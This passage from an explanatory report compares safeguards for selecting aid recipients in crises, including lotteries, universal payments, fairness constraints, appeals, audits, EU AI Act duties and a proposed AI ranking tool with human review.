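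Mani and Mvukiyehe (2021) registered a trial in the Congo, *Finding and Lifting Up the Poor and Vulnerable*, to compare selection by chiefs, communities and public lotteries in 385 villages, with social cohesion and conflict among the outcomes. The trial could settle more of this, but its registration, last updated in July 2021, lists no results.

Public lotteries are at least practical in difficult places. A public works program in the Central African Republic used them to choose workers and aimed to reach 35,500 people in all 71 districts, according to Paris Peace Forum's *LONDO* (2018). *Can Public Works Enhance Welfare in Fragile Economies?* (Alik Lagrange, Buehren and colleagues) found that the program raised participants' monthly earnings by about 10%, which is evidence that the jobs helped, not that the lottery did. In the Kiryandongo refugee settlement in Uganda, GiveDirectly planned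 to pay all 10,000 households and used a lottery only to decide who would go first, according to IDinsight.

### Explaining the decision

Explaining how a model reached a particular decision is harder than stating a rule on an entitlement card, and the evidence that it helps is weaker, partly because researchers mean different things by trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2021 review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing. An explanation that "raises trust" in one study might only make people like the system more.

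*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* found that calling a hiring or bail algorithm fair raised people's opinion of it. The type of algorithm described accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust in the hiring experiment and 16% in the bail experiment. But participants couldn't check the description, so an agency might get the same approval by calling an unfair model fair. An accurate explanation doesn't guarantee acceptance either, as England's exam regulator found after publishing its full method on results day.

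An explanation also has to make sense to the person who receives it. In Chad, Schnitzer and colleagues found that residents did not understand why a carefully run proxy means test had chosen some of their neighbors and not others. One recipient said that people left out insulted recipients and blamed the choice on favoritism.

Simpler models would be easier to explain, and they aren't always much less accurate. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* examined German records to see which information best predicts long-term unemployment. Data on people's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the predictive benefit, and four other groups of data added comparatively little. A rule based on that history could be simple enough for a caseworker to explain in one sentence.

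Agencies keep formulas secret for fear that people will cheat, and Olken reports an experiment that tested this fear. In Indonesia's 2015 poverty census, the government asked about flat-screen televisions in some provinces but not others. Six months later, households in the provinces where it had asked were about 16% less likely to report owning one in a separate survey. Sales of televisions didn't appear to fall, and the difference in answers had disappeared by the following year. The government had not published the formula's weights, so full disclosure could lead to more cheating.

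### Reaching more people or predicting better

No safeguard can make up for a budget too small to cover everyone in need. *AllotNet* cites figures showing that humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8% in 2025. The UN's appeal for 2026 counts 239 million people in need, but its core plan covers 87 million, so even perfect selection would leave out 64% of those in need.

An agency with extra money could pay more households or collect better data on whom to pay. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* simulates this choice with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Interviewing a household costs $13 and each payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices. The simulation starts from a typical program that has data on 20% of households and pays 5%.

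If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, paying an extra 1% of households does far more good than interviewing an extra 1%, but it also costs about eight times as much. The added benefit is roughly proportional to the added cost, so the typical program already has about the right balance between the two and should expand both together.

The answer changes if help counts for more when it goes to poorer people. The simulation uses a standard formula in which the benefit of a payment *b* to a household with income *w* is

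[(*w* + *b*)^(1 − *ρ*) − *w*^(1 − *ρ*)] / (1 − *ρ*)

where a higher *ρ* gives more priority to the poor. With *ρ* set at 3, as in the simulation, $100 does about seven times as much good for a household living on $500 a year as for one living on $1,000. Finding the poorest households then becomes much more valuable, and the program should spend most of its early budget on data. Two officials who both want to help the poor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to hire interviewers or send more payments.

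In the Sahel, Schnitzer and colleagues clearly favor expanding coverage over improving selection. Cash programs there typically reach under 5% of people, while 40% or more are poor. The people selected are also often about as poor as those left out, so better selection can't help much.

### Paying everyone

The simplest way to avoid an unfair list of recipients is to pay everyone, but each recipient then gets less. Suppose an agency has $20,000 for 1,000 households, 200 of them poor. If it pays every household $20, the poor get $4,000 in total. If it instead pays $100 each to 200 households chosen by a formula that misses half the poor, the poor get $10,000.

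Olken describes similar results from simulations for Indonesia and Peru. Paying about 19% of the population increased welfare far more than paying everyone from the same budget, even though the narrower program missed about 30% of the intended recipients in Indonesia and 20% in Peru. Dropping the selection process saves little money. Indonesia's annual spending on its poverty census is about 0.3% of the aid that depends on it, and Schnitzer and colleagues put the average cost of selection in the Sahel at 2.7% of transfers.

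The case for paying everyone is much stronger where most people are poor. In the Niger experiment, 85% of households were below the poverty line, and the program paid 43% of all households about $480 each. Choosing those households by proxy means test would have reached about 47% of poor households, since 93% of the households the test chose were poor. Dividing the same money equally among all households would have given each about $206 and reached all of the poor, but their share of the money would have been 85% instead of 93%.

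Paying everyone might also prevent some conflict, though the evidence is mixed. In one region of Chad, where over 97% of households were poor and 40% got aid, 85% of households reported a conflict between local households in the past year. In another region with the same program, 40% did. In Niger, the share reporting any conflict fell by 22 percentage points after a program with similarly limited coverage began, whichever selection method the village had used. So leaving out many poor people is not enough to cause conflict. Paying everyone in some villages could also cause resentment in the villages that got nothing instead, and Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no research on tensions between communities.

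### Softer cut-offs and fairness rules

A hard cut-off gives one family the full payment and a nearly identical neighbor nothing. Yamin proposes a payment rule that reduces this gap by varying the amount with a family's estimated shortfall below the poverty line and the reliability of that estimate.

In a simplified example, two families both appear to be $40 below the poverty line, and the average shortfall in their area is $20. The data on the first family are good, so the rule moves its estimated shortfall only a quarter of the way toward the average, to $35. The data on the second are poor, so its estimate moves three-quarters of the way, to $25. If the budget covers only the part of each estimated shortfall above $15, the first family gets $20 and the second gets $10. A family with a slightly smaller estimated shortfall would get slightly less rather than nothing.

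In simulations for nine African countries, the rule achieved 24.5% of the improvement that perfect information would allow. The usual rule achieved 14.6% with simple predictions and 20.7% with those of a more flexible machine-learning model, so using the predictions more carefully helped more than improving them. These figures assume that money does some harm when it lifts a family above the poverty line, an assumption based partly on Cameron and Shah's findings about BLT.

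The rule has had no field test, and it could easily seem unfair. Two families who appear equally poor would get different amounts because the agency knew less about one of them, whereas people expect a fair procedure to be consistent. The family with less data might also be the one interviewers found hardest to reach.

Developers can instead build a fairness requirement into the model itself, but they have to decide which kind of fairness they want. Suppose North and South each have 1,000 households. North has 400 poor households and South has 200, and there are 300 grants. Even if the model never mistakes a rich household for a poor one, three reasonable requirements lead to three different divisions:

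| Requirement | Grants to North | Grants to South | Exclusion error, North | Exclusion error, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the same share of households | 150 | 150 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Miss the same share of the poor | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Same gap between share poor and share paid (Togo's demographic parity) | 250 | 50 | 37.5% | 75% |

The conflict comes from the difference in poverty rates, so better predictions can't remove it. A politician from South could call the last two divisions biased, and one from North could say the same of the first. The Bangladeshi flood ranking, which had a similar requirement built in, reduced a gap between districts partly by making larger errors in some of them. None of this shows which division the public would accept, which is a reason to choose the requirement openly before anyone knows who will gain from it.

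### Appeals, reserves and other routine precautions

Appeals are among the safeguards experts recommend most often, and Schnitzer and colleagues also recommend grievance procedures. But there is little evidence about who uses them. In the card trial, village leaders reported only whether certain kinds of complaint had occurred, not whether the poorest families complained or whether complaining got anyone onto the list. If confident and well-connected people complain more, an appeals process could make a list less fair.

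An appeal can correct a mistake only if there is money left to pay for it. An agency with 1,000 grants could hold back 50 for successful appeals, which would let it add families without removing others, but 50 families would wait longer. A reserve of that proportion suits a list with only a few serious mistakes. It would have been far too small for BLT, which paid 18.6 million households and missed about 9 million eligible ones. Covering those households would have required a reserve nearly half the size of the program.

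In a randomized trial in Bihar, volunteers greatly increased the number of flood alerts that households received. This gives some indirect support for letting people register for aid without a phone or internet connection, since volunteers might also help them sign up. However, filling in a form for someone gives a volunteer more power than passing on a warning does.

In Togo, a model about 18 months old had lost much of its advantage over choosing the poorest districts, which supports regular retraining. But a fixed schedule may not be enough, since a disaster can suddenly change who is poor. It would be safer to run a short survey after any major shock and check the old model against it before using the model again.

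Audits should start with a random sample of residents rather than a list of applicants. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites a review in which the median registry for proxy means tests covered only 21% of a country's households, ranging from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina. An auditor who sampled from a typical registry would miss most of the population. Interviewing residents takes longer, but it can show whether people missed out because they had no phone, never heard of the program, failed to register or got a bad score, and each of these problems needs a different solution.

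### Legal duties and human review

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or organizations acting for them, use them to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". *AllotNet* points out that this rule covers a charity's own tool only if the charity is acting for a public authority. Systems that set priorities for emergency calls, dispatch first responders or triage emergency patients are also high-risk. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. For most of these systems, people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

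The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Emergencies don't suspend the duties altogether. A national authority can allow a system into use before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, but only for a limited time while the assessment continues, and human oversight is still required.

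The Act generally doesn't cover programs that governments outside the EU run for their own residents, which leaves out most of the world's emergency aid. The civil rights complaint in Texas shows that a legal right can depend heavily on who enforces it.

*AllotNet*, published in November 2026, proposes a stricter form of human review. Its model would learn from people's answers to 27 dilemmas about whom to help first, then rank households and build a queue for a human reviewer. It would not be allowed to reject anyone. The developer tested it on 5.6 million simulated sessions with preferences he had fixed in advance. It passed all 16 planned checks, although he concedes that two are weaker than their titles suggest. The checks show that the model can recover patterns planted in artificial data, but it has not been trained on any real data, so they don't show whether its rankings would be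 accurate or acceptable.

The rule against rejection may also be less effective than it seems. If there is money for 300 of 1,000 households and the reviewer starts at the top of the queue, the households at the bottom will get nothing even if nobody rejects them. They may be worse off without a formal refusal, because they would have no decision to appeal. A reviewer could reduce the problem by checking a random sample from the bottom of the queue and sending everyone an answer by a fixed date.

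The table lists the safeguards roughly in order of the strength of their evidence.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | What it costs in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement cards | Randomized trial: 26% more subsidy, but more protests | Needs a finished list and a way to deliver cards |
| Public posting of the list | Same trial: roughly doubled the gain from cards | Reveals who is poor |
| Applications in person | Randomized trial: recipients 20% poorer | Lost wages; misses people who can't travel |
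| Help from local volunteers | Randomized trial of flood alerts, not of registration | Training, pay and supervision |
| Public lotteries | Surveys disagree on whether people find them fair | Ignores differences in need |
| Explanations | Online experiments on hiring and bail: higher ratings for algorithms described as fair | Staff time and some risk of cheating |
| Wider coverage or universal payments | Simulations: best where most people are poor | More money, or less for each person |
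| Payments adjusted for uncertainty | Simulations: more accurate, no data on perceived fairness | Amounts that are hard to justify to neighbors |
| Retraining | Simulation with Togo's data: more accurate | A new survey, which took two weeks in Togo |
| Fairness requirements in the model | Tests on past data: smaller gaps, larger errors for some | One group's gain is another's loss |
| Appeals with a reserve | No trial of accuracy, fairness or stability | Some families wait longer |
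| Audits that include non-applicants | Togo's analysis found where people dropped out, with no test of a remedy | Interviews with a sample of all residents |
| AI ranking with human review | Artificial data only | Enough reviewers to reach the whole queue |
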